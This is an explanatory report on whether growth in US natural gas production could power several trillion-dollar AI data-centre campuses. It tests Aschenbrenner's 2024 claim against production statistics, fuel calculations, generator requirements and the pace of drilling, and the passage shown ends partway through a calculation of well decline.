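# Whether US natural gas production growth could power multiple trillion-dollar data-centre campuses within a decade

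## The claim, and how gas becomes computing power

Natural gas, which is mostly methane, generates more electricity in the United States than any other source. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, reported that its share was 43% in 2023 in *Use of natural gas-fired generation differs in the United States by technology* (2024). Data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run artificial intelligence, are a fast-growing customer for that electricity, and some of their owners now burn gas on site because the grid cannot connect them soon enough. Whether gas can power the far larger campuses they have in mind depends as much on construction as on how much gas the country can produce and who else wants it. Wells, pipelines, generators and permits all take time, so a country with plenty of gas can still have too few generators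 to burn it.

### What Aschenbrenner claimed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team and was starting an investment firm, gave an early and specific answer in June 2024 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He began with the size of training clusters, the groups of linked chips on which a company trains a model. The computing power behind the largest AI systems had grown about threefold a year for almost a decade. He extended that trend and projected a cluster of 1 gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) in 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. By 2028 it would be 10 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and by 2030 it would be 100 GW, cost $1 trillion and draw over 20% of US electricity production. These figures are for one training cluster and exclude the power needed to run finished models for customers.

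Aschenbrenner saw two ways to supply this inside the United States. One was gas, with the cluster in West Texas or in southwest Pennsylvania by the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing rock formation. He called 10 GW "super easy" and 100 GW "pretty doable". He thought US gas production had "almost doubled in a decade", and that if it did so again over the next seven years, it could power multiple trillion-dollar data centres. He said the obstacle was that Microsoft, Amazon and others had made climate commitments that kept them from using gas. The other way was to use solar power, batteries, small reactors and geothermal energy, which would need sweeping deregulation. He wanted both and thought the country had to take at least one.

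The working is in Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of an essay series that Aschenbrenner released the same day. There he put output from the Marcellus and the neighbouring Utica shale at about 36 billion cubic feet a day (Bcf/d), enough to run just under 150 GW of ordinary generators or 250 GW of the most efficient plants. A 100 GW cluster would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in ten months. (At his figure of around 0.01 Bcf/d per well, 1,200 wells yield 12 Bcf/d, and at his best efficiency that supports about 83 GW. The per-well figure is a round one, so the gap may mean little.)

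He said in the interview that gas production had almost doubled in a decade, but wrote in the essay that it had "more than doubled". A footnote shows that his calculation doubles only shale gas, from about 70 Bcf/d in 2020, and uses all the additional gas for computing. That would generate 3,322 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, enough for almost four 100 GW clusters, which is evidently where the word "multiple" comes from. Doubling all US gas production would add considerably more.

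### Four statements in one

The claim includes the premise that US gas production roughly doubled in the decade before 2024. Published statistics can show whether this is true, given a start year and a consistent data series.

It also includes the claim that if production doubles again, there would be enough gas to power several campuses. This is arithmetic, and the result depends on the efficiency of the power plants, the share of new gas that other buyers take, and the size of a "trillion-dollar" campus, which was 100 GW in 2024 but would be far fewer gigawatts at present costs.

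In the interview, Aschenbrenner said production *can* double in seven years, without strictly predicting that it would. The change of period matters more than his phrasing suggests. Doubling in ten years takes steady growth of about 7% a year, while doubling in seven takes about 10%, so the interview version would require growth to accelerate.

The remaining assumption is that someone can build the equipment as fast as gas production grows. Aschenbrenner left this out of his sentence about doubling in the interview, but he addressed it in Situational Awareness, where he called generators and turbines the "harder part". He estimated that 100 GW of gas plants would cost $100 billion and that a combined-cycle plant, the efficient type, would take about two years to build. The calculation leaves out processing plants and gas pipelines.

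Seven years from the interview is 2031, a year after his own date for the 100 GW cluster. The wider question is whether gas could power such campuses within a decade, by 2036. A doubling in 2034 would therefore be too late for the claim but still relevant to the wider question.

### Units of power and gas

A watt measures power, the rate at which a machine uses or produces energy. The energy used or produced over time is measured in watt-hours. EIA's *Electricity explained Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Aschenbrenner puts total annual US electricity production at about 4,250 terawatt-hours.

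*Capacity vs. Energy*, a primer from the grid operator ISO New England, defines a generator's nameplate capacity as the manufacturer's figure for the most it can produce without exceeding its design limits. Average output is lower. In 2022, according to the EIA, US combined-cycle plants produced about 56% of what they could have produced at full capacity all year. Simple-cycle turbines produced about 13%, largely because grid operators use them only when demand peaks. A data centre needs power day and night, so a campus that relies on its own generators needs spare ones to cover repairs. It must also generate more than its IT load, the power its computers draw, to cover cooling and electrical losses.

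The glossary of EIA's *Natural Gas Monthly* (2026) separates three measures of gas production. Gross withdrawals are everything that comes up the well. Marketed production excludes gas that operators reinject, vent or flare, along with impurities such as carbon dioxide. Dry production also excludes the liquids, such as ethane and propane, that processing plants extract. US marketed production averaged 118.5 Bcf/d in 2025, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *US natural gas output hits record as Permian, Appalachia lead growth*, and the dry figure for any year is several per cent lower. Comparing dry production in one year with marketed production in a later year therefore overstates growth.

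A gas plant's heat rate is the fuel energy, in British thermal units (Btu), that it burns for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it generates. A plant with a lower heat rate needs less gas to generate the same amount of electricity.

### From the well to the pipeline

Producers drill some wells for gas and others for oil, which often brings up gas too. EIA counts a well as a gas well if it produces more than 6,000 cubic feet of gas per barrel of oil. Output of gas from oil wells, called associated gas, depends more on oil drilling than on gas prices, so it can rise in West Texas even when local demand for gas is weak. Where gas is the main product, its price has to cover the cost of drilling, which varies by rock formation. EIA reports that wells in the Haynesville formation of Louisiana and Texas are 10,500 to 13,500 feet deep, while those in Appalachia average 4,000 to 8,500 feet.

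Small gathering lines carry the raw gas to a processing plant. EIA's *Natural gas explained Delivery and storage* describes the steps there: operators separate out oil and water, strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide with an amine solution, dry the gas, and then chill it to split methane from the heavier hydrocarbons. A new plant takes roughly two years from announcement to completion. Phillips 66 announced a 0.3 Bcf/d plant in West Texas in April 2025 and planned to start it in the first quarter of 2027, according to Inspectioneering's *Phillips 66 to Build a New Gas Processing Plant in the Permian Basin* (2025). Kinetik, a pipeline and processing company, committed $260 million to a plant of the same size in New Mexico in May 2026 and expects to finish it in the second half of 2028, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Kinetik to boost Delaware basin gas processing capacity with $260-million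 KLII*.

The time needed for the next step, the transmission pipeline, depends heavily on whether the route crosses a state line. An interstate pipeline needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which grants one if it finds that the "public convenience and necessity" require the project (Fifth Circuit, 2025). According to Landry's *FERC advances Gulf South, Kinder Morgan, and MVP gas projects*, permitting took a decade for the 31.3-mile Southgate extension of the Mountain Valley Pipeline, from Virginia into North Carolina, and the line should enter service in 2028. Opponents can also sue. A 2023 statute limited the courts' role in the main Mountain Valley case, and a report for Congress, *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) Natural Gas Permitting and Litigation* (Parfomak and Vann, 2025), lists similar legislation among the options for other projects.

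A pipeline inside one state avoids most of this. Builders completed about 6.3 Bcf/d of new pipeline capacity in 2025, and roughly 65% of it was intrastate and outside FERC's jurisdiction, according to EIA's *Most natural gas pipelines built in 2025 connect the South Central United States* (2026). The federal approval process may also get shorter, because FERC proposed in *Revisions to the Blanket Certificate Program* (2026) to let companies build larger and costlier interstate projects without a case-by-case order.

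A shortage of pipeline space can reduce gas production. At Waha, the trading hub of West Texas, the spot price stayed at or below zero for more than four months until 16 June 2026, and producers shut in wells until it recovered, S&P Global reported. The region had too little takeaway capacity, the pipeline space needed to carry its available gas elsewhere.

A campus also needs a lateral, the branch line from the main pipeline to its site. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (2026), Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on this market, describe a 13.2-mile lateral in Louisiana that is planned to enter service 19 months after its federal filing. It will serve utility plants that supply a Meta campus. They also warn that a pipeline on a map is weak evidence that a campus can get gas. The campus needs a firm contract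 for a set daily quantity at a set delivery point, because a pipeline operator can curtail interruptible service when the line is full.

### From the generator to the data hall

Gas plants differ mainly in what they do with waste heat. A simple-cycle turbine burns gas to spin a shaft and releases the hot exhaust. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust to boil water and drive a steam turbine. According to EIA, combined-cycle plants make up 280 GW of the 491 GW US gas fleet. The newest of them typically burn less than 7,000 Btu of gas per kilowatt-hour, while simple-cycle plants typically burn more than 10,000. A campus powered by simple-cycle turbines therefore typically needs over 40% more gas than one powered by the newest combined-cycle plants for the same electricity.

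The size of generating units affects how quickly they can be delivered. Holbrook and colleagues put the heavy-duty turbines that suit combined-cycle plants at roughly 400 megawatts (MW) each. Aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted for power generation, range from 30 to 115 MW. Reciprocating engines, which have pistons like a truck engine's, produce about 0.5 to 20 MW each, so a large campus needs hundreds of them. Fuel cells generate electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without a flame, and emit much less of the nitrogen oxides (NOx) that air regulators limit.

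Those limits can determine which type of machine a developer chooses. Regulators count what a plant would emit if it ran at full capacity all year. A simple-cycle plant that could emit 250 tons of any one pollutant faces a full federal review, with air-quality modelling and public comment, and the threshold for combined-cycle plants is 100 tons. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that 250 MW of fairly clean generation, at 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, would emit about 241 tons a year. A gigawatt campus using the same equipment would far exceed either threshold.

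The owner also has to finance the plant, find transformers and switchgear, and hire people who can build it. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, of whom the United States has 10,200. Engine plants don't need boilermakers, but they need electricians, who are also needed to build the data hall next door.

A data centre can get electricity from either side of the meter, the point where its wires meet the grid's. A grid-supplied data centre buys power from the public network and keeps generators for emergencies. A behind-the-meter campus gets power from plants on its own side. It may also draw on the grid, export surplus power without importing any, or be off-grid, with no connection at all. Many owners use their generators as a temporary supply until the utility connects them. Behind-the-meter power is attractive because it gets data centres running sooner. SemiAnalysis' *How AI Labs Are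 Solving the Power* estimates that starting a 400 MW data centre six months earlier is worth billions of dollars. By September 2026, Microsoft, one of the companies whose climate pledges Aschenbrenner saw as the obstacle, had signed for more than 5 GW of behind-the-meter capacity that year.

The last link is harder without the grid. AI training's power draw swings fast, and a modern turbine's low-emission burners work properly only above about half of its rated output, so a sudden drop in computing can push the plant outside its emissions permit. An off-grid campus must also provide two things a grid would otherwise supply: inertia from spinning mass, which steadies the frequency, and the surge of current that lets a circuit breaker detect a short circuit. Turbines and engines can deliver five to ten times their rated current into a fault, according to Holbrook and colleagues, but batteries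 and fuel cells deliver only 1.2 to 2 times, and a campus that relies on them alone may be unable to clear short circuits.

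## Calculations of how much gas a trillion-dollar campus would burn

The gas a campus burns depends on how much electricity it draws and how efficient its generators are. Generator efficiency is well understood, but the draw depends on how many gigawatts $1 trillion buys, and current estimates of that are far below the one Aschenbrenner used in June 2024.

### How large a trillion-dollar campus would be

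Aschenbrenner priced a 100 GW cluster at $1 trillion, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Recent estimates of the full cost, including chips, are roughly four times that. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts a 1 GW campus at about $41 billion. Its worked example is a 200 MW training campus costing $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure.

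Those 200 MW include cooling and electrical losses. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes a power usage effectiveness (PUE, total power divided by IT power) of 1.2, so the campus's computers draw about 167 MW, and the campus costs about $49 billion per gigawatt of IT load.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, has a lower figure. Its *Methodology* gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction. A year earlier, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The group counts IT power as 1.14 times server power, so this is about $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power, almost the same as the current figure. Among other estimates, the broker Bernstein arrived at about $35 billion in 2025, while Nvidia, which sells most of the chips,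 spoke of $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

The largest announced campus may cost more per gigawatt than any of these. OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 GW of IT capacity in Pike County, Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). Nelson, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*, cites a New York Times report that construction could cost as much as $500 billion. That would be about $62 billion per gigawatt, although $500 billion is the top of the range and may include costs that the other estimates exclude.

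At $38 billion to $62 billion per gigawatt of IT load, $1 trillion buys 16 to 26 GW. At $50 billion per gigawatt, it buys 20 GW, and with a PUE of 1.2 the campus would draw 24 GW. Including a private power plant in the budget makes the campus only slightly smaller. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for an off-grid site costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT load, and adding that to Epoch AI's price of $38 billion reduces the IT load from 26 GW to 23 GW.

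Aschenbrenner expected the 10 GW cluster of 2028 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, or at least $20 billion per gigawatt. His price for 2030 therefore depended on the cost per gigawatt falling by half or more in two years. But Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price, a 100 GW campus would cost $4.1 trillion. Three such campuses would draw 300 GW, about as much as the entire US construction pipeline in *Financing the AI Buildout*. That pipeline has 183 GW due to be finished by 2032 and another 118 GW later.

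Both sizes are still worth calculating, because the 2024 claim was about 100 GW campuses and a trillion dollars now buys about a quarter of one. Both are also far larger than anything in operation. The biggest running site is the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 1.04 GW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The biggest planned site in the same ranking is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2.26 GW in the second quarter of 2028. At Epoch AI's price it would cost about $86 billion. (These are estimates from cooling equipment and chip counts, and about 80% of them should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.)

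Epoch AI ranks a planned site only after construction starts, so its list omits the more ambitious proposals. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in Pike County in 2028 and the rest by 2032. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 projects announced since 2021, each above 100 MW. It finds that the largest are multi-gigawatt AI campuses whose developers intend to run their own off-grid power.

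Recent growth makes a 20 GW site within the decade conceivable. The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued from New Carlisle's present size, the record would reach 8 GW in spring 2029, 20 GW in mid-2030 and the equivalent of Aschenbrenner's 100 GW in early 2032. Actual plans already lag this trend. Pike County would reach 8 GW about three years later than the trend implies, and no developer has announced a 20 GW site in the United States with contracts as firm as Pike County's. The trend is also based on little more than two years of data, from a period when companies could still find sites with spare grid capacity.

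### The fuel formula

A campus's daily gas use follows from its load and its generators' heat rate:

gas per day = load × 24 hours × heat rate ÷ energy content of gas

A 1 GW load uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. An efficient new combined-cycle plant burns about 6,400 Btu of gas per kilowatt-hour, so supplying that load takes about 153.6 billion Btu a day. Pipeline gas contains about 1,036 Btu per cubic foot, so the plant would burn about 148 million cubic feet a day, or 0.15 Bcf/d.

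*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) offers two checks on the heat rate of 6,400 Btu per kilowatt-hour. It gives fuel cells a heat rate of 6,000 to 7,000 and describes that as on a par with combined-cycle plants. It also puts the efficiency of large combined-cycle plants above 60%. A kilowatt-hour is 3,412 Btu, so 60% efficiency would mean a heat rate of about 5,700, below the 6,400 used here. Most of the gap arises because turbine makers usually leave out the heat that escapes as water vapour in the exhaust, while gas sellers charge for it. Including that heat raises 5,700 to about 6,300.

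Simple-cycle turbines, at 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, need 0.23 Bcf/d for the same gigawatt. Large piston engines need roughly 0.20 Bcf/d, at about 8,600 Btu per kilowatt-hour. The table applies these three rates to both sizes of campus, assuming every computer is running and including cooling. Aschenbrenner's 100 GW figure already covers the cluster's whole power draw, since he equated it with over 20% of US electricity production, so the table adds no extra cooling for that campus.

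| Total draw | Combined cycle (Bcf/d) | Engines (Bcf/d) | Simple cycle (Bcf/d) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 GW | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| One campus at present costs, 24 GW | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Three campuses at present costs, 72 GW | 10.7 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| One campus as claimed in 2024, 100 GW | 14.8 | 19.9 | 23.2 |
| Three campuses as claimed in 2024, 300 GW | 44.5 | 59.8 | 69.5 |

Powering the computers alone at the three smaller campuses would take about 9 Bcf/d of gas with combined-cycle plants or 12 Bcf/d with engines. Cooling and other overheads account for the rest of the campuses' gas use.

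Aschenbrenner's fuel figures agree with these rates, working out at 0.24 Bcf/d per gigawatt for ordinary generators and 0.14 for the most efficient. His price per gigawatt, however, is now badly out of date.

### What a doubling would fuel

US dry gas production is now about 110 Bcf/d, judging by the marketed total for 2025. If it doubled and all the new gas were used for electricity, that gas could supply about 740 GW from combined-cycle plants, 550 GW from engines or 475 GW from simple-cycle turbines. Even simple-cycle turbines, the least efficient of the three, could supply four 100 GW campuses. The claim is therefore right that if production doubled and the new gas went to data centres, it could power multiple campuses of the size Aschenbrenner had in mind.

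Doubling US gas production would supply far more than is necessary for campuses of the size that $1 trillion now buys. Three of them running at full power would need gas equal to 10–15% of present production, depending on the generators used. Production would have to grow by about 1–1.4% a year to supply that within ten years, or by 2–3% a year to supply it by 2031. Three 100 GW campuses would need production to rise by 40–63%, still less than a doubling.

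These calculations assume that the campuses get all the additional gas. LNG exporters, factories and other power plants will compete for it, so production would have to grow enough to meet their added demand as well. The calculations also leave out delivery, and a campus can run short of gas despite record production if its pipeline is late.

Combined-cycle plants burn the least gas for the power they produce, but they take the longest to get. Holbrook and colleagues argue that a data centre earns so much that accepting 30% lower efficiency to start sooner is an easy decision. If so, the table's engine and simple-cycle columns are better guides to a campus's gas use in its first years than the combined-cycle column, at least where the campus generates its own power.

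### Fuel volumes at announced projects

Developers' figures offer a check on the formula. The redevelopment at Homer City, Pennsylvania, would burn roughly 750 million cubic feet of gas a day to produce up to 4.5 GW, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Largest Gas-Fired Power Plant in the U.S. Coming in Western Pa*. At 4.5 GW, that is 0.17 Bcf/d per gigawatt and implies a heat rate of about 7,200 Btu per kilowatt-hour, a little worse than that of the newest combined-cycle plants.

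Published figures for the Pike County campus's gas plants imply lower gas use per gigawatt. JBIC, the Japanese state-owned bank, describes a project of up to 9.2 GW. One Green Planet, an environmental news site, puts the Ohio project's fuel requirement at about 1.2 Bcf/d, in an article that draws on reporting by Inside Climate News. That works out to 0.13 Bcf/d per gigawatt, or about 5,600 Btu per kilowatt-hour at full output, less than the 6,400 a good new plant needs. The most likely explanation is that someone assumed the plants would run below capacity. At 6,400 Btu per kilowatt-hour, 1.2 Bcf/d would run 9.2 GW of plants at an average of 88% of capacity.

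The pipeline company Energy Transfer agreed to supply CloudBurst, a data-centre developer, with up to 450,000 million Btu of gas a day at a site near San Marcos, Texas, enough for about 1.2 GW of power, according to BIC Magazine. That is about 0.43 Bcf/d, or 0.36 Bcf/d per gigawatt. Burning all of it to produce 1.2 GW would take about 15,600 Btu per kilowatt-hour, over 50% more than a typical simple-cycle turbine uses.

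But the contract sets a maximum, and an off-grid campus has reason to reserve more gas than it expects to burn, because it cannot draw on the grid if it exceeds its daily allowance. It's also possible that the 1.2 GW covers only the computers. With enough cooling for a Texas summer, the campus could then draw about 1.7 GW, and simple-cycle turbines would need around 420,000 million Btu a day, close to the contracted maximum. The announcement describes the 1.2 GW as electric power, so this is only a guess.

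The figures for Homer City and Pike County fall on either side of the formula's 0.15 for combined-cycle plants. CloudBurst's figure is an upper limit on deliveries, and using it to forecast gas demand would give more than twice the combined-cycle result.

### Peak draw and average draw

The table shows gas use on a day when every computer is running and cooling demand is at its peak. Pipelines and generators have to be able to meet that demand, but a campus would burn less gas on an average day, for two reasons.

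A campus's peak gas use depends partly on cooling. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, because cooling equipment must handle the hottest afternoons. The overhead is lower over a whole year, and Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025. Air cooling tends to need more power at the peak than evaporative cooling, so a site that saves water may need more generators. OpenAI has chosen air cooling for Pike County. If a 20 GW campus needed a peak PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.2, its maximum draw would rise from 24 GW to 28 GW, and a combined-cycle plant would burn 4.2 Bcf/d on the worst day instead of 3.6.

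Computers in a data centre rarely all run at full power. In its cost model of a typical 1 GW data centre, Epoch AI assumes that IT equipment uses 71% of its rated power on average, based on four separate estimates, and that PUE averages 1.14. Multiplying the two gives an average draw of 0.81 GW for each gigawatt of IT capacity. At that rate, the 20 GW campus would average about 16 GW and burn 2.4 Bcf/d in combined-cycle plants, a third less than at its peak. Three such campuses would average 7.2 Bcf/d, or 11.3 Bcf/d with simple-cycle turbines.

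This average may be too low for AI. Van Nieuwerburgh describes an AI campus's demand as nearly continuous, and a company that has spent two-thirds of its budget on computing equipment has a strong reason to keep it busy. Pandey and colleagues note that generator manufacturers quote heat rates for ideal conditions, usually maximum output, and that efficiency drops substantially below half of maximum output. A campus that used 30% less electricity than its maximum would therefore probably save somewhat less than 30% of the gas.

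### Spare generators

A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators. The clearest example is the 1.4 GW OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas. Holbrook and colleagues report more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each there. Pandey and colleagues put the total nameplate capacity at 2.3 GW, 64% more than the IT load.

Most of the excess covers cooling. According to Pandey and colleagues, the peak draw of a Texas site is typically 1.4 to 1.5 times its IT load, even when the grid supplies it, and spare engines add another 10–17%. Multiplying 1.4 by 1.17 gives 1.64. So perhaps 2.0 to 2.1 GW of the engines could be needed at once on a very hot day, and the rest allow for breakdowns and maintenance. Estimating the campus's gas use from its 2.3 GW nameplate capacity would give too high a figure, because some engines will be idle or running below full power.

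Pandey and colleagues report that generator vendors recommend installing at least N+1 machines, and possibly N+1+1, where N is the number needed to carry the load. The first spare covers a sudden failure and the second covers maintenance, although on a large site each "1" may be several machines. In one worked example, a site that needs 200 MW would have 26 engines of 11 MW each, or 286 MW in total. Twenty-three would run at about 80% of capacity, and if one failed, the other 22 would raise their output slightly to cover it. The last three would be in maintenance or on standby. With 30 MW aeroderivative turbines, the site would need nine, or 270 MW. Seven would run near full output, where turbines are most efficient, while the eighth stood ready to start and the ninth stayed in reserve. Hot weather reduces a turbine's output, so a site in the Southwest might need ten or eleven.

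Very large turbines are harder to back up. If one 400 MW turbine supplies most of a site, its spare is another 400 MW turbine, and Pandey and colleagues suggest that the simplest backup may be a second power plant. Developers can mix sizes instead. At Socrates South in Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building a 200 MW supply for Meta from 15 turbines of three models and 15 piston engines, with a combined capacity of 306 MW. The turbines carry the steady load, and the engines start quickly if a turbine trips. Pandey and colleagues infer from the mixture that Williams took whatever machines it could get soonest.

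A grid connection can replace many of the spares. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026) reports that SB Energy and its parent SoftBank plan at least 10 GW of new generation for the 8 GW of computers in Pike County. That is 1.25 times the IT load, compared with 1.64 in Shackelford County, and OpenAI says the new plants will connect to the grid. Some operators install fewer spares and accept more interruptions, which is harder for a campus that serves paying customers around the clock. Large training clusters already fail often for other reasons, so an occasional loss of power matters less. Pandey and colleagues report that this let xAI and the developer Crusoe avoid overbuilding at their first sites.

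At Shackelford's ratio, an off-grid trillion-dollar campus with 20 GW of computers would need about 33 GW of generators. In a cooler place, with a peak PUE of 1.2 and the same share of spare generators, it would need 26 to 28 GW. Three such campuses would need roughly 80 to 100 GW, or 16–20% of the US gas-fired fleet. Three campuses of 100 GW each would need about 330 to 350 GW, or around 70% of the fleet.

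A 33 GW campus powered entirely by the same 4.25 MW engines would need about 7,700 of them. Pandey and colleagues assume each engine needs minor servicing after every 2,000 hours of running, which would mean about 650 services a week if all of them ran constantly.

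## The historical record: how fast gas production has grown

US gas production has grown quickly since 2005, but not as quickly as Aschenbrenner said. According to EIA's *U.S. Dry Natural Gas Production* (2026), output rose from 24.2 trillion cubic feet (Tcf) in 2013 to 37.7 Tcf in 2023, an increase of 56%, or 4.5% a year. The fastest ten-year growth since the shale boom began was 64%, from 2009 to 2019, which falls short of both Aschenbrenner's "almost doubled" and the "more than doubled" in his essay.

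He may have meant shale gas, since the footnote behind his calculation covers only shale. Shale output grew faster than total production because some of it replaced declining output from older fields. But a campus can burn gas from any well, so total production is the better test.

### Growth rates since 1946

Dry gas production doubled in the 17 years from 2005 to 2022. That pace depends on a favourable starting point, because production in 2005 was the lowest since 1992. Production didn't pass its 1973 peak until 2011. The table converts EIA's annual totals into daily averages.

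| Period | Start (Bcf/d) | End (Bcf/d) | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1946–1953 | 10.9 | 22.1 | 102% | 10.6% |
| 2005–2022 | 49.5 | 99.3 | 101% | 4.2% |
| 2009–2019 | 56.5 | 92.9 | 64% | 5.1% |
| 2013–2023 | 66.3 | 103.2 | 56% | 4.5% |
| 2016–2023 | 72.7 | 103.2 | 42% | 5.1% |
| 2015–2025 | 74.2 | 107.6 | 45% | 3.8% |
| Doubling from 2024 to 2031 | 103.1 | 206.1 | 100% | 10.4% |

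Doubling gas production in seven years would take growth of 10.4% a year, more than twice the rate of the decade to 2023. The only seven-year doubling in the series ended in 1953 and added about 11 Bcf/d, whereas another one now would have to add 103 Bcf/d. Production grew 42% in the best seven years of the shale era, 2016 to 2023.

Annual growth has been very uneven. It was fast enough in 2018 and 2019, when production rose by 12.6% and 10.2%, but production fell slightly in 2020. It hardly changed in 2024 and grew by 4.1% in 2025. So the industry can grow at the necessary rate for a short time, but it has never sustained that rate for seven years at anything near its present size.

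The slow start has also made the 2031 date harder to meet. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) reports a November 2026 EIA forecast that output will reach 117.6 Bcf/d in 2027. If it does, output would then have to grow by 15% a year for four years. Doubling by 2036 is more plausible, as it would take growth of about 6% a year from 2025, compared with 5.1% in the best decade of the shale era. At the 2013–2023 pace, production would double around 2040.

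### What drove the growth

Shale is a dense rock whose gas sits in tiny, poorly connected pores, so a vertical well releases little of it. Drillers learned to turn the bit and run the well sideways through the shale, often for a mile or more. They then crack the rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure, which is called hydraulic fracturing. The sand holds the cracks open so that gas can flow to the well. Horizontal wells now account for 90% of oil and gas production, according to Industrial Info (2025).

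The horizontal part of a well, called the lateral, has become much longer. In the Permian Basin of West Texas and New Mexico, wells with laterals shorter than 5,000 feet made up 43% of wells completed in 2015 and 4% of horizontal wells in 2025, according to EIA data reported by EUCI. Some laterals now exceed 15,000 feet. A longer lateral drains more rock from one vertical hole and drilling site. Permian output has grown even though the number of new wells has stayed fairly stable.

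Rig counts have therefore become a poor guide to production. COMPRESSORtech2's *Lower 48 rig counts fall* reports that the number of active oil and gas rigs outside Alaska and Hawaii fell from 750 in December 2022 to 517 in October 2025, while output of both fuels set records. Only 120 of those 517 rigs were drilling for gas.

Much of the recent growth has come from wells drilled for oil. RBN Energy, an energy-market research firm, reports from EIA data that the Permian's marketed gas production rose by 60% between 2021 and 2025, from 17.2 to 27.6 Bcf/d, while its oil production rose by 39%. Gas grew faster because each barrel of oil came with nearly 4,200 cubic feet of gas in 2025, up from 3,600 in 2021. As producers drain an oil reservoir, its pressure drops and more of the dissolved gas bubbles out. If the gas-to-oil ratio had stayed at its 2021 level, the Permian would have produced about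 24 Bcf/d in 2025, so the higher ratio accounts for over a third of the increase.

Most of the growth in the 2010s came from Appalachia. Production from the Marcellus and Utica shales rose from less than 2 Bcf/d to 33 Bcf/d in that decade, according to RBN Energy (2025). Total US dry gas production grew by about 36 Bcf/d between 2009 and 2019, though the comparison is rough because the two figures may measure gas at slightly different stages of processing. Appalachian output then stayed within a narrow range in the first half of the 2020s, mostly because the region lacked the pipelines to carry more gas out.

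The Permian has since become the main source of growth. EIA's *U.S. natural gas production reached a new record in 2025* (2026) reports that national marketed gas production rose by 5.3 Bcf/d that year, with 81% of the increase coming from Appalachia, the Permian and the Haynesville. The Permian alone added 2.7 Bcf/d, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *U.S. natural gas production set a new record in 2025* (2026), although Appalachia remained the largest producer, with 31% of the total. Oilfield Technology (2026) reports that the Haynesville averaged 14.9 Bcf/d, 4% more than in 2024.

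### Decline curves

A shale well produces fastest in its first weeks, because the gas closest to the new cracks is under high pressure and escapes quickly. The remaining gas has to seep through nearly solid rock to reach a crack, so the flow drops steeply at first and then ever more slowly. A well may still produce a little gas after 30 years.

A region's output is the sum of thousands of such curves, and it falls as soon as drilling stops. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that if all investment in shale gas and tight oil ended at once, production would drop by more than 35% within 12 months and by a further 15% the following year.

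Most new wells therefore only replace the lost output of old ones. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* of December 2025 shows that in the third quarter of 2025, newly completed wells in Appalachia added about 1,005 million cubic feet a day (MMcf/d) of output each month, while output from existing wells fell by 986 MMcf/d. The region's 36 rigs therefore raised production by only 19 MMcf/d a month. Over a year, Appalachia loses and replaces about 12 Bcf/d, which is a third of its production and nearly as much as a 100 GW campus would burn.

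In the same quarter, new wells in the 48 contiguous states, excluding federal waters in the Gulf, added 3,322 MMcf/d of production each month, while output from older wells fell by 2,988 MMcf/d. About 90% of the new output therefore only replaced what older wells lost. EIA smooths these figures and estimates the most recent months, but the remaining 10% adds up to 4 Bcf/d over a year, in line with recent national growth.

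### Wells and rigs for a 100 GW campus

A 100 GW campus with combined-cycle plants would need about 15 Bcf/d. EIA's Appalachian figures can be used to estimate how much drilling that would take. Operators there completed 213 wells in the third quarter of 2025, or 71 a month, and each new well added about 14 MMcf/d. Each rig drilled an average of 5.6 wells in the quarter, or about 22 a year.

If wells never declined, 15 Bcf/d would take about 1,060 of them. To allow for decline, the calculation needs a curve for the average well. A standard simple form is:

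output after *t* years = initial output ÷ (1 + *D* × *t*)

Here *D* sets how quickly output falls. Situational Awareness assumes that a well yields about 20 Bcf over its lifetime. With an initial output of 14 MMcf/d and a life of 30 years, that total implies a *D* of about 0.85. The well's output then falls to 7.6 MMcf/d after one year, 5.2 after two, 2.7 after five and 1.5 after ten. This illustrative curve is fitted to two numbers, and real wells vary widely around it.

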